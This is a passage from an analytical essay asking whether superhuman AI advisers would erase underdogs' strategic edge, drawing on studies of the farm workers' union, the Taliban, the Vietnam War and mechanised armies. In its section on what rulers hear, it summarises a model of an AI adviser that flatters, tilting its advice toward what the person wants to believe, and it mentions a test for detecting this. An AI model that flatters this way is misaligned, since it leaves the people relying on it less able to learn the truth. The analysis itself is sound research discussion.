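The Teamsters eventually tried to copy the association's approach. According to Ganz, they never understood it and couldn't reproduce the association's capacity to devise it and keep adapting it. Outsiders may still be able to supply cleverness, because the Teamsters were copying moves that someone else had designed for a different situation. An AI adviser could explain the reasoning behind a move and suggest another the next morning if it failed. Ganz values a stream of good choices, and a permanent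 adviser could provide a stream of suggestions, though not the ability to act on them.

### How far to trust the explanation

Ganz was a longtime organiser in the movement he studied, which gave him access few researchers have, but also a reason to think well of the people he worked with. He made much the same case in an earlier article, *Resources and Resourcefulness* (2000), so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

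Ganz also picked the case because the underdog won. Including two rivals that failed makes his study stronger than most success stories, but with only three organisations, almost any difference between them could explain the result. Knowing that a team won also makes it easier to see deep motivation and open-minded debate in it. A fair test would rate the strategic capacity of many groups before anyone knew the results. Ganz says that he didn't test any single factor and is offering a framework for others to try elsewhere.

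Other accounts give the leaders less credit. Libcom's *Book review* of Frank Bardacke's history *Trampling Out the Vintage* describes the union as a step or two behind the farm workers, whose militancy had produced a wave of strikes between 1959 and 1962. Ganz himself says that the rival AFL-CIO initiated the 1965 strike, which created a crisis for the association. The association's leaders may have been skilled mainly at using a revolt that others had started.

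Wells and Villarejo (2004) conclude that at certain points in the union's decline in the 1980s and 1990s, its own strategic choices did more damage than the harsher political climate that people usually blame. According to the review, Chavez put his energy into building an "intentional community" of leaders and volunteers, and organising farm workers became almost an afterthought. The encyclopedia entry *Marshall Ganz* adds that Chavez purged long-serving leaders and made loyalty to himself the main requirement for a job.

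This fits Ganz's theory quite well. He argues that an organisation can lose strategic capacity even as its resources grow, if its leaders become too alike, stop tolerating dissent or no longer answer to members. In the late 1970s the union had far more money and members than in 1965, yet it seems to have made worse strategic choices. But its political surroundings had also changed, so its decline is only suggestive evidence.

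### How outlawed groups learn

Criminal and insurgent groups have strong reasons to learn, since a mistake can lead to prison or death. In *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, Kenney (1999) thought that corruption and a shortage of money, the usual answers, only partly explained why Colombia's government had failed to reduce its drug trade. Traffickers also changed their behaviour in response to experience, kept what worked well enough, and stored it in routines and in members' memories.

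For *From Pablo to Osama* (2006) he interviewed former traffickers and compared how traffickers and the officials pursuing them learned. He calls the process *competitive adaptation*, in which each side keeps changing its practices in response to the other. Most trafficking groups were loose networks of relatives, friends and old contacts, not the giant cartels described in news reports. Personal ties helped wary people trust one another and pass on what they had learned, but the need for secrecy encouraged them to share as little as possible.

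The drug trade carried on after the government dismantled several of its leading organisations, including those in Medellín and Cali. Its survival doesn't prove that each group was clever, since an industry can improve just because careless firms disappear and others copy the survivors.

Kenney found little inventiveness among Islamist militants in Spain and Britain. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), which draws on interviews with militants, officials and researchers, describes groups with limited capacity to develop new methods and pass them on. They learned mostly from other people in person, and the internet played a minor role. Secrecy kept novices away from those who could teach them. Even a relatively successful attack involved careless mistakes that led investigators to the culprits. A later article, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*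 (2010), adds that written knowledge was of little use until people turned it into practical experience in a particular place, and that getting this experience exposed them to arrest.

Michael Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, measured how common innovation was among armed groups by counting those that had adopted suicide attacks, a tactic that spread from the early 1980s. From a list of 823 groups, he kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, because many of the rest barely existed as organisations. Of those 233, 41 (18%) had adopted the tactic.

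The tactic is cheap, so money doesn't explain why the other groups didn't adopt it. Horowitz argues that it demands a different kind of organisation, and that members of established groups resist changes that make their expertise less relevant. Among religious groups, the estimated chance of adoption was 50% to 60% for those up to five years old, 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. Among non-religious groups, the chance was at most 7.5% in the first five years, and age made no significant difference. Links to Al Qaeda also made adoption more likely. Horowitz thinks this is because much of the know-how was *tacit*, meaning it was easier to show than to write down.

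Age is a doubtful measure of flexibility. Horowitz counted the years from each group's founding to 2006, so his "young" groups are the recently founded ones, and any tactic that spread late would look like a young group's tactic. He replies that adopters tended to be young when they adopted, even early on. Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and found no support for his theory after correcting what they saw as faults in its design. They found instead that groups fighting militarily powerful states were more likely to adopt the tactic. In a later H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, they argued that size would be a better guide to a group's flexibility than age.

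If Horowitz is right, good advice would often fail because the organisation couldn't change enough to use it. On Gilli and Gilli's account, groups change when a strong opponent makes their old methods useless, and advice might mainly help them notice this sooner. Both studies count adoptions, not victories, so they can't settle whether innovating helped. They also concern a tactic rather than strategy. Goerzig (2019), in *Deradicalization Through Double Loop Learning*, notes that many studies of militant groups' learning focus on weapons and tactics and neglect changes in a group's basic approach or aims, which are closer to strategy.

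Theo Farrell's *Unbeatable* (2018), a study of the Taliban, draws on many interviews with the group's leaders, officials and field commanders. Farrell based each of his main findings on several interviews. The people he interviewed tended to exaggerate their popularity and to say little about help from Pakistan, which he considers their most important source of money, training and supplies.

The Taliban took about four years to make guerrilla tactics official policy, even though the movement had roots in the guerrilla war against the Soviet Union and so already knew they worked better. In 2006 and 2007 its units in Helmand province attacked British outposts head-on, and British intelligence estimated their dead in the thousands. Field commanders then moved towards guerrilla tactics, but in October 2008 about 300 fighters still attacked the provincial capital, and air power killed around half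 of them. The leadership issued a general order to avoid direct combat only in 2010.

Part of the trouble was that the Taliban were made up of semi-independent networks, whose commanders sometimes tried to leave the fighting to one another. A more centralised command eased this. Farrell, following other researchers, traces the idea to a faction of Hezb-i Islami, a rival party from the Soviet war. The faction had experience of such a system and helped form the Taliban's leadership council in Peshawar. The system spread because the council, helped by foreign money, could press the reluctant southern networks to adopt it.

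The Taliban were quicker to exploit the government's weakness in the countryside. Many villagers wanted someone to settle their disputes, and the official courts were slow and corrupt. One elder said that to settle a dispute over one *jerib* of land (about a fifth of a hectare), you would have to sell twenty jeribs to pay the courts. Taliban courts could decide such a case in hours. When military pressure made fixed courts dangerous in 2009, Taliban judges in Helmand began to move around.

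Farrell attributes much of the Taliban's resilience to *social resources*: the bonds that members had formed in religious schools and earlier wars, and their ties to villages with grievances. *Why Did the Taliban Win?*, a later article, likewise describes the Taliban as politically astute and resilient but not militarily sophisticated. Guests on an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast instead emphasize skilled leaders of small units, whom a movement has to recruit and train. They say that ideology, social ties and material resources aren't enough for guerrilla warfare without such leaders. On either account, the deciding factor was something the Taliban had built up over years.

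### What an adviser could supply

An adviser can supply knowledge of the available moves more easily than the other three abilities, but a lack of that knowledge doesn't seem to have decided either of these cases. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters knew what a boycott was, and the Taliban knew how guerrillas fight. A new movement without experienced members would gain more from this kind of advice.

Diagnosis depends on where the information is. Much of what the association needed to know about Schenley was public, including what the company sold and where. A good AI adviser could have ranked every grower in Delano by how much damage shoppers could do to it. The adviser would have had more trouble judging how much resentment a corrupt court was causing in a Helmand village, because the people who knew were the farmers who had paid the bribes.

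Ganz describes invention largely as combining familiar ideas from different settings. Software with broad knowledge of churches, unions and protest movements should be good at this, and Diplodocus has already found board-game moves that experienced players avoid. But a new move also has to suit the people making it. A Lenten pilgrimage was convincing when Catholic farm workers walked it, but might have looked like a stunt if the Teamsters' head office had organised it. AI systems may also suggest similar ideas to everyone.

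An adviser can give only limited help with the fourth ability, carrying out the plan. It could have planned the route to Sacramento, booked the church halls and coached the speakers. It could also have warned the Taliban in 2006 against attacking outposts head-on, but someone would still have had to make dozens of commanders obey.

Of Ganz's three elements, learning practices seem the easiest to teach. The Commons Library's *Understanding and Assessing Your Organization's Strategic Capacity* offers groups a survey and a plan for a day-long meeting to examine their habits. An AI adviser could go further by recording what a team expected from each action and asking afterwards what went wrong. Ganz notes that people in a minority tend to conform to the majority, so a group gradually loses its range of views. An AI adviser could keep arguing for the minority view because it has no friends or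 job to lose.

Superhuman advice might also do harm. Leaders who can get a good answer at any time may stop having the debates that taught them to think, much as outside grants can free them from having to learn. A leader who drives out his critics, as Chavez reportedly did, can stop consulting a critical AI adviser or tell it to be more agreeable.

In Ganz's account, motivation keeps leaders thinking about a problem when others would give up, and it also gets people to make sacrifices. An AI adviser could do much of the thinking for leaders, since it can keep searching for options without getting tired or discouraged, but it can do much less to make people willing to sacrifice. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments won small donations and mostly short-lived changes of opinion, whereas strikers risk their income for months. An adviser could still help indirectly by finding a first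 fight the group can win, because small successes, as Ganz says, build motivation.

Ganz's case also depends on trust, which isn't one of his three elements. The leaders' ties to churches gave them information and allies. Catholic and Episcopal bishops urged their followers to join the march. An adviser could have told the Teamsters to seek the same support, but a bishop's answer would probably have depended on who was asking and what he knew of them.

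Commitment and trust are a problem for the erasure argument because they are neither advice nor material resources, and two equally well-advised sides could have very different amounts of them. The difference needn't favour the underdog. Governments can have loyal supporters too, and the AFL-CIO's officials were challengers themselves but lacked the association's commitment.

### Could it get local knowledge by asking?

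A superhuman adviser might be able to get local knowledge by asking for it. It could interview all four thousand volunteers in the imaginary opposition movement on the same evening, in whatever language they prefer, and compare their answers. It could ask the dockers which foreman is respected, who is in debt and what happened in the last strike. Most people never tell their leaders such things because nobody asks. An adviser could learn more of this than the association's leaders, who could only talk to so many people.

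The objection is right about facts that people know and are willing to share, but often they aren't willing. Farrell's interviews followed careful protocols, and his subjects still exaggerated some things and kept quiet about others. Paying for information can make it less reliable. Farrell reports that when American forces in Afghanistan offered bounties for Taliban members, people denounced those they were feuding with, or innocent people, to collect the money. Cross-checking can expose some false answers, but it can't recover what everyone has a reason to hide, as members of a banned movement would if they thought the police might read the transcripts.

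Tacit knowledge is harder to collect, because people can't fully describe it. An experienced organiser can often tell when a meeting is about to turn against a strike, but may not be able to explain how. A superhuman interviewer would draw out more of this knowledge than a questionnaire does, and might learn some of it from recordings. The recipients would then have to turn the advice back into skill through practice, as Kenney's militants did with their manuals.

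Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. Ganz argues that organisers often can't get the information they need for a good decision before they begin, because it depends on how others respond. In February 1966 nobody could have said whether Schenley would settle. The company may not have known until the marchers were on the road and newspapers were reporting on them daily. An adviser could have estimated the odds, and perhaps proposed an easier test than a 300-mile walk, but the association would still have needed people willing to carry it out.

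## Why strong opponents fail to adapt

Strong actors often persist with a losing strategy, and underdogs rely on this persistence. A boycott or a guerrilla campaign can work for years if the other side keeps responding in the same way. This *rigidity* can come from *ignorance*, when leaders don't know that their strategy is failing. It can come from *incentives*, when officers, agencies or courtiers would lose promotions, budgets or influence if the strategy changed. It can also come from *commitment*, when a side can't quickly redirect its forces, equipment, alliances and promises.

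If strong opponents usually fail to adapt out of ignorance, AI advisers are a serious threat to underdogs. The ministers facing the imaginary port strike could ask whether the arrests were helping, learn that they weren't, and stop them. But a minister who already knows this may still depend on the police chief who ordered the arrests, and better advice wouldn't change that.

The Vietnam War is a useful test because American leaders had plenty of advice, some of it correct, and left detailed records of what they did with it.

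### What Washington knew about Vietnam

Robert Komer ran American support for *pacification*, the effort to protect South Vietnamese villagers, improve local government and break up the insurgents' political organisation. He had been a CIA analyst and a White House official before President Johnson sent him to Saigon (The American Interest, 2006). In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, a RAND Corporation study, Komer (1972) asked why nearly 550,000 troops and more than $150 billion had achieved so little.

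He concluded that American officials had understood their problems better than most people realised. Counterinsurgency had been prominent in their stated policy since 1955, and they experimented at some point with every programme it seemed to need. But they tried none of this on a large scale until 1967. Even in fiscal year 1968, bombing and offensive operations cost almost $14 billion, while pacification and repairing and developing the country got $850 million, about one-sixteenth as much.

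Correct analysis did reach President Johnson. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, was fighting a war of attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. In November 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Johnson that the enemy seemed able to replace its losses. Westmoreland's headquarters later accepted that enemy strength had grown by 42,000 that year.

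When the generals asked for up to 210,000 more troops in spring 1967, the Pentagon's civilian Systems Analysis office studied the previous year's small-unit fights. It found that the enemy largely controlled its own losses by choosing when to fight, so sending more American troops would have little effect on enemy deaths. If that was right, no realistic number of extra troops could make attrition work.

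Komer was surprised by how little of this critique appeared in the memos of that spring. Officials argued mainly about the political risk of calling up the reserves, and Johnson approved a small part of the troop increase. After the Tet offensive in early 1968, the analysts made the same point and more officials agreed with them. Johnson again approved only a small increase, but nobody sent new orders to Vietnam, and the army carried on with attrition.

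The analysts did help to hold down troop numbers, and studies of the bombing of North Vietnam contributed to Johnson's decision to suspend it. He could limit troop numbers and suspend the bombing from Washington, but changing how half a million soldiers fought required their commanders' cooperation.

Many of those commanders thought they were winning. In *The Unchangeable War*, Jenkins (1970) listed nine obstacles to change, drawing on his time as a Special Forces captain and as a planner at headquarters in Saigon. Three were the beliefs that new methods wouldn't work, that the present ones were working, and that more troops would finish the job. The second belief was easy to hold because the army measured success by enemy deaths, which kept exceeding its own. Komer adds that the intelligence services concentrated on locating large enemy units and neglected the network that ran the insurgency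 in the villages.

An adviser that officers trusted could have corrected some of these beliefs. But Jenkins thought the problems were not hard to identify, since many people who had looked at the war had reached very similar conclusions.

The good advice is easier to recognize in hindsight than it was at the time. Johnson heard from many people and had no special reason to trust the Systems Analysis office about guerrilla war. An adviser with a long record of beating human strategists would have been harder to ignore. Komer had a personal reason to believe that pacification could have succeeded, which he partly acknowledges. His evidence that the critique of attrition reached senior leaders is much stronger than his evidence that his own alternative would have won.

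### What officers and agencies stood to lose

Enemy dead were also the main measure of a commander's ability. General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in 1968, wanted to focus on protecting the population and issued a directive that played down body counts. Jenkins says the directive ran against the career interests of the battalion commanders who had to carry it out.

Komer found the same problem in other parts of the war effort. Superiors often had no reliable information about what air and artillery units had hit, so they tended to judge the units by how many sorties they flew or how much ammunition they fired. The Navy and Air Force preferred expensive Phantom jets to propeller-driven planes because using jets in Vietnam got them more jets for their inventories. Ambitious officers wanted to command American units rather than advise the South Vietnamese on pacification, which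 did little for a career. Advisers usually left just as they had learned the job.

Criticism was risky too. Komer quotes two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who wrote that an officer who defended an alternative policy could expect worse fitness reports. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained at least twice about Systems Analysis's work on Vietnam. Enthoven and Smith also thought Johnson and his advisers wanted candid assessments but wouldn't accept the friction with the military that came with getting them. A better adviser wouldn't have removed the president's incentive to avoid that friction.

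One senior officer in Saigon said he would be damned if he let the army, its doctrine and its traditions be destroyed "just to win this lousy war". The army's most important job was to deter the Soviet Union in Europe, so rebuilding it for Vietnam could have been a mistake even if doing so won the war. A superhuman adviser might have agreed with the officer. Some of what looks like rigidity to the underdog may therefore continue even when the stronger side has excellent advice, because it is reasonable.

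Better measures of success might help, but armies have chosen bad replacements before. Lee (2025), in *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods*, describes how the American military in Iraq came to treat reconstruction money as a weapon. She quotes a State Department official who served there in 2009 and 2010 as saying that the army graded units on how much cash they spent. This rewarded spending whether or not it brought victory closer, much as the body count had rewarded killing. An adviser could probably design a measure that is harder to game, but it would still have to capture what villagers will do when the soldiers leave, which is much harder to measure than deaths or spending.

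### Armies built for a different war

Arreguín-Toft points out that armies are slow to retrain and re-equip. Lyall and Wilson go further in *Rage against the Machines* (2009), arguing that the way modern armies are built makes them bad at fighting guerrillas.

"Rage Against the Machines" covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which rebels used guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% after it. Other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%.

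Nineteenth-century armies bought, requisitioned or stole food from local people, and so learned who held power, who hated whom and who might help them. These armies were often brutal, but they usually knew whom to reward and whom to punish. A mechanised army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from elsewhere, needs many of its soldiers to run and repair vehicles, and lives on large bases. It struggles to tell insurgents from other villagers, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them towards the rebels. Lyall and Wilson call this lack of local knowledge "information starvation". It also makes the army slow to learn that its approach is failing.

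To test this, they looked at 167 wars after 1917 and counted each government's soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before the war. The least mechanised quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. With factors such as foreign aid to the rebels held constant, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter cut the estimated chance of a government victory by 50% (95% interval 7% to 89%). Some of their other intervals include drops of more than 100%, which is impossible for a probability, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

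The result for helicopters was starker. Governments that deployed more than 25 won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. This is harder to interpret, though, because governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles for 17,000 soldiers, while the 101st Air Assault Division had 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, for 20,000. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot. A task force of 35,000 that included the 4th averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. Soldiers who patrolled on foot described learning the names of shopkeepers and imams and the places where insurgents hid bombs.

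The 101st did better overall, but Lyall and Wilson call this comparison only suggestive. They surveyed just 25 soldiers and marines, and the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace. The 101st also had more helicopters than the 4th, 161 to 96, which doesn't fit well with the finding that helicopters are associated with defeat.

If mechanised armies do so badly against guerrillas, why do governments keep building them? Lyall and Wilson think industrial countries invested so heavily in these armies during two world wars that they became hard to abandon. Other countries then copied them, partly because tanks were a mark of a modern state. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen became at least as mechanised as the countries they copied, even though states like these often faced more danger from rebels than from foreign armies. Lyall and Wilson don't think military bureaucracy is the root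 cause, because countries with very different political systems have all mechanised.

An adviser could tell such a government to buy fewer tanks and hire more infantry. A government that also fears its neighbours might have good reason to refuse, and one that wants tanks for prestige might refuse anyway. Even if it agreed, the new army would take years to build.

### How much do the tanks matter?

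Later research on Iraq suggests that armies have more room to adapt than this. In his MIT master's thesis, *Death before dismount?*, Moyer (2011) points out that the American army suppressed much of the insurgency in 2007 while it was still heavily mechanised. He compared Iraqi provinces and found little evidence that mechanisation decided the results. He thinks outcomes improved when units used their existing forces differently.

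The infantry officer Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden reached a similar conclusion, which Van Wie describes in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. An American armoured brigade arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents held most of the city and were making nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks to clear neighbourhoods and repel counterattacks. As it regained control, it sent out more foot patrols and set up 12 outposts among the residents. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Local tribes were turning against al-Qaeda at about the same time, so the decline wasn't due to the brigade's methods alone.

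Van Wie and Walden also found that between 2004 and 2008, mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that soldiers behind armour have more time to identify a target before they shoot. Marius Mehrl's *Force Mechanization and Violence against Civilians* covers many conflicts between 1986 and 2016. Van Wie reports that Mehrl found no significant relationship in either direction.

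These studies don't refute Lyall and Wilson, who compared whole countries over two centuries. An army could be badly designed for guerrilla war even if some of its brigades overcame the problem. But if Moyer and Van Wie are right, an army can keep its tanks and change its methods within months. That would be bad for underdogs, because an adviser could recommend such a change without requiring a new army.

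A superhuman adviser would have to recommend the right adaptation, and experts disagree even about why past successes worked. In September 2005, an American armoured cavalry regiment and Iraqi troops retook the city of Tal Afar. They had surrounded it with a 12-mile earth wall, assembled 8,000 soldiers and bombed insurgent headquarters. Afterwards they set up 26 outposts inside the city. Violence fell, and American leaders treated Tal Afar as a model of how to win over a population. Lee argues that they drew the wrong lesson, because overwhelming force came first, and the reconstruction money and talks with tribal leaders helped only once the city was secure. Moyer cites the same operation as evidence that a mechanised unit can succeed by changing how it treats the population.

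Lee's report was not peer-reviewed and relies partly on interviews with officers who took part, but she is right to warn that even an army eager to learn from its own success can draw a false lesson. A superhuman adviser might be better at separating the causes of a success, but it couldn't check its answer by repeating the Tal Afar operation without the bombing.

### Strong actors that learned

The British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, from 1948 to 1960, is a standard example of successful learning. In his 2002 comparison of Malaya and Vietnam, John Nagl argues that the British army learned better than the American army largely because of its organisational culture. The British were readier to take up ideas from the field, while the Americans kept to the large-scale conventional warfare they preferred.

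Komer's account supports the American half of this comparison. Americans mostly dismissed the lessons of Malaya because conditions there were different, and the lessons of France's earlier war in Vietnam because the French had lost. An American army historian who visited the French military attaché in Saigon in 1963 learned that no other American had come to see him.

But culture is only part of the explanation. Britain governed Malaya for most of the campaign, so it could give orders to the police and civil service. The Americans had to persuade an independent South Vietnamese government, and the Americans rejected a combined command mainly because it would look like colonialism. Britain's results against insurgents are also better than the average for other countries in Lyall and Wilson's data, but that average includes wars before 1914, when most governments won.

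Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more recent case. Van Wie lists weaknesses in infantry, logistics and command that hampered Russian ground forces. After failing to take Kyiv in 2022, Russia withdrew from northern Ukraine. It then called up about 300,000 reservists and built deep defensive lines, which largely held against Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. It also greatly expanded its use of drones.

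Russia changed how it fought but kept fighting for Ukrainian territory, so its case is better evidence of flexible methods than of a willingness to reconsider the war. It still counts against the idea that a large, authoritarian state can't adapt. The difference from Vietnam may be partly due to the stakes. Many American officers saw Vietnam as an aberration (the fifth of Jenkins's nine obstacles) and expected their careers and their next war to be elsewhere. Russian officers could hardly think that about Ukraine. If the stakes did make a difference, a strong actor is most rigid in the contests it cares about least. Mack thought the weak also do best in those contests, so underdogs may still benefit from their opponents' rigidity even when both sides get excellent advice.

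### What a ruler gets to hear

An adviser depends on what people tell it. Officials may hide bad news to avoid blame or exaggerate good news to win promotion, so a ruler can be the last to learn that a policy is failing. Komer says that reports on pacification in Vietnam before 1967 were highly subjective and misleading. His organisation had to create new ways of measuring conditions in the countryside and later added surveys of villagers.

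The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could make this problem worse for autocrats. A system trained on the records of a censored and frightened society may repeat the ruler's mistaken beliefs back to him. If he acts on those beliefs, his officials produce more records that seem to confirm them.

A superhuman adviser would presumably know that its data were biased and allow for it. Distorted records often contain something that nobody thought to distort. Even the Pentagon's analysts used the military's own reports of small-unit fights to show that attrition was failing. An adviser could also compare a governor's account with food prices, absences from work or satellite pictures. This would probably help more with visible facts, such as whether a road is open, than with people's intentions, which citizens of a dictatorship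 have good reason to conceal from any system that reports to the dictator.

The adviser might also soften bad news. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

People who know that the AI flatters them can discount the predictable part of the flattery, but they still learn less, because the AI's messages vary less with the facts. Suppose an adviser says "the war is going well" both when it is and when it is going slightly badly. A minister who knows about this habit won't be falsely reassured, but he still can't tell which is true. People who don't know about the flattery believe what they are told.

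Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does most harm when what people want to be true differs from what they already believe. Applied to a war, the model suggests that flattery matters more for a leader who badly wants to win but has begun to have doubts than for one who is already sure of victory. Those doubts also make the first leader the most likely to change a failing strategy.

The model is about political advice to individuals, and a government could buy an adviser trained to be blunt. Egorov and Sonin also suggest checking for the problem by varying the preferences and prior beliefs that a user states and seeing how the answers change. A minister's staff could ask about the same offensive while posing in turn as its author, its critic and a neutral historian. But the staff would have to want to know whether their adviser had the problem, and a ruler who punishes pessimistic generals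 may not reward them for running the test.

### Getting others to follow the adviser

Even a ruler who believes the advice needs other people to act on it. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) modelled this problem in *AI as Strategist*, which has the same title as Mazarr's paper. In his model, different managers make the decisions. Each decision earns something if it is right on its own, and more for every other decision it fits with. A strategist announces a few choices so that everyone else can fit theirs around them. But the managers may disagree about what is best even with the same information, and they will follow the announcement only if they expect others to.

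As a simplified example, suppose an adviser recommends that the army and the police both move into the villages. The police chief values staying in town at 1. He values moving at 3 if the army also moves, and at 0 if it doesn't. He should move only if he thinks the chance that the army will move is better than one in three. If he thinks it is one in four, he stays, even though he agrees that the plan is good. The army's commander may be making the same calculation about the police.

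A strategist can solve this by being believed or by having the authority to give orders. Gans finds that the more credible the strategist is, the less it gains from that authority. He assumes that AI is strongest where there is plenty of data and weaker where decisions call for judgement. An AI strategist would therefore need the least authority where its analysis is best, because people would already agree with it.

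Changing strategy mid-war is close to the opposite case. There are few comparable examples, experts disagree, and each agency suspects that the others won't move. On Gans's model, an AI adviser would most need control over decisions in these conditions, but it is hard to imagine generals handing it over. His paper is a thought experiment that hasn't been peer reviewed, and he doesn't test the model on real organisations. A superhuman adviser might also earn trust in matters of judgement after enough successes. But trust earned in business or chess may not carry over to war, and an army fights few wars in which to earn it.

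Underdogs can have the same trouble. The Taliban's leaders took years to get their commanders to stop attacking outposts head-on. A strong actor usually has more agencies to coordinate, but it also has more power to compel them.

### Going round the people who resist

A superhuman adviser could help the ruler change the institutions. It could identify who would lose from a change and find a way to compensate them, set up a new body outside the old chain of command, or tell the ruler which officials to replace. Komer recommended several similar reforms, including rewards for officers who adapt, specially chosen managers and independent organisations for unfamiliar tasks.

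He had already tried the last of these. In 1967 the United States created Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS), which put military and civilian advisers on pacification under one management. Komer, who led it, believed the progress made between 1969 and 1971 showed that pacification was feasible, though he admitted that other things had helped, including the enemy's heavy losses in 1968. At the least, CORDS shows that a large bureaucracy can set up something new in the middle of a war. But it came about twelve years after counterinsurgency became part of American policy, and Komer eventually concluded that the progress had come too late, according to The American Interest.

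An adviser could have designed CORDS in 1962. Its design probably wasn't the main obstacle, but a clear plan for winning over each agency might have saved several years. Such a speedup is probably the most serious threat that good advice poses to the underdog in this kind of war, because a strong actor can remain somewhat rigid as long as it changes before its own public gives up.

Jenkins's experience suggests how such a plan could still fail. Abrams commanded the American forces and ordered a new approach, but he only partly got his way. Jenkins concluded that people have to understand and accept a change, or they will change the labels and carry on as before. CORDS escaped the army's habits by running its own war, but this made it harder for Abrams to bring everything under one plan.

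Replacing people is even harder when the regime depends on them. Some American advisers wanted action against corruption in South Vietnam. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) argues that corruption was an integral part of the country's political system. It cites a CIA analysis of the contradiction in American aims, which were to reform the government and win over the peasants without disturbing the political and social order the French had left behind. Komer thought the United States had plenty of leverage over Saigon and used too little of it. But Saigon had leverage too, because the Americans couldn't let it collapse. An adviser could have described this problem perfectly and still not found a solution that Washington would accept.

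Officials can also consult their own advisers. A general who expects to lose his command could ask how to delay the reform, which allies to recruit and what to tell the newspapers. If he can use the same adviser as the president, access to advice is equal inside the government as well. The president can still dismiss him, but purges frighten the remaining officials, who then send worse information.

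Of the reasons strong opponents fail to adapt, ignorance is the one superhuman advice is most likely to fix, at least where leaders want to know the truth and the evidence isn't hidden in people's heads. Underdogs whose plans depend on an opponent missing something obvious will probably lose that advantage.

Incentives against adapting would weaken more slowly. Good advice could make reforms easier and quicker, and a leader facing a serious defeat would have a strong reason to push them through. These incentives would be most likely to persist where the contest matters little to the strong actor, or where the people who block reform also keep the ruler in power.

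Prior commitments would probably be the longest-lasting obstacle to adapting, but the Iraq studies suggest that they constrain equipment and alliances more than everyday methods. They would also matter less over time if governments consulted advisers before buying tanks or making promises to allies. An underdog could exploit the limits of an opponent's existing army for years, but the designers of the next army might have planned for guerrillas.

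## The argument that equal advice removes the underdog's edge

An opponent that stops making obvious mistakes is harder to beat, but an underdog might still outthink it. According to the erasure argument, equal advice would take away that possibility as well. The argument has four premises:

- Underdogs who win do so by choosing better than their opponents.
- Equal advice closes the gap in choosing.
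- Both sides act on the advice.
- The gap in resources remains.

If all of these are true, resources decide the contest.

The claim that underdogs win through cleverness is only partly true. In the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, a mismatch between the two sides' approaches could account for roughly one in six of the weaker side's wins. Surprise, timing and diplomacy probably explain some of the others, but so do foreign aid and the difference in stakes, which equal advice wouldn't remove. Underdogs could therefore still win many wars even if equal advice eliminated every strategic edge.

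The claim also covers only underdogs that won. Even if all of them were cleverer than their opponents, the premises would imply only that *clever* underdogs have something to lose.

### Outsmarting a corporation

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how AI could erode human influence, gives the clearest version of this argument as it applies to AI. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) asks what would happen if everyone had a personal AI that was loyal to them. In a longer paper, *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human work and thinking.

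Kulveit's example is a lawsuit against a large corporation. The corporation can already afford better lawyers, and he thinks giving AI to both sides would leave the individual worse off than now. Today both sides rely on human thinking, so a corporation's legal strategy is often no better than the best person working on it, and a clever plaintiff can beat that person. But if the plaintiff has a cheap AI model and the corporation runs a far stronger one at full power, Kulveit expects the plaintiff's model to lose.

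This is mainly an argument about unequal advice. If both sides had the same model and could run it for as long as they liked, the lawsuit would no longer illustrate his point. The plaintiff could no longer outsmart the corporation, but the corporation couldn't outsmart the plaintiff either.

Two other parts of his case would still hold. One is about coordination. Suppose a corporation has more AIs than anyone else, but they are no smarter. They can share information and work towards one goal, while the AIs of a thousand customers serve a thousand people who want different things. Each customer might be better off if they all sued together but still prefer to let the others pay for it.

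The other part is about what AI would do to organisations. Kulveit argues that human brains are poorly suited to running a corporation, because information gets lost between people and a few people have to make too many of the decisions. AI that took over the corporation's thinking could remove these problems, which an individual doesn't have, so the same technology would improve the corporation more than the person suing it. The AI would then be doing the managers' jobs, not just advising them. That would also weaken some of the incentives that kept the American army from adapting in Vietnam, because the prospect of promotion needn't influence an AI doing a colonel's job.

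Kulveit is fairly tentative about this, and says nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the bargains people reach. His research group tried to study the question by having AIs of different strengths negotiate with each other, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding. He also thinks personal AIs would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

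One commenter on Kulveit's post had proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate under fixed rules like an enormous parliament. The commenter agreed that this would work only if the government banned more powerful private AIs, because otherwise people who started out rich or took the most risks would pull ahead.

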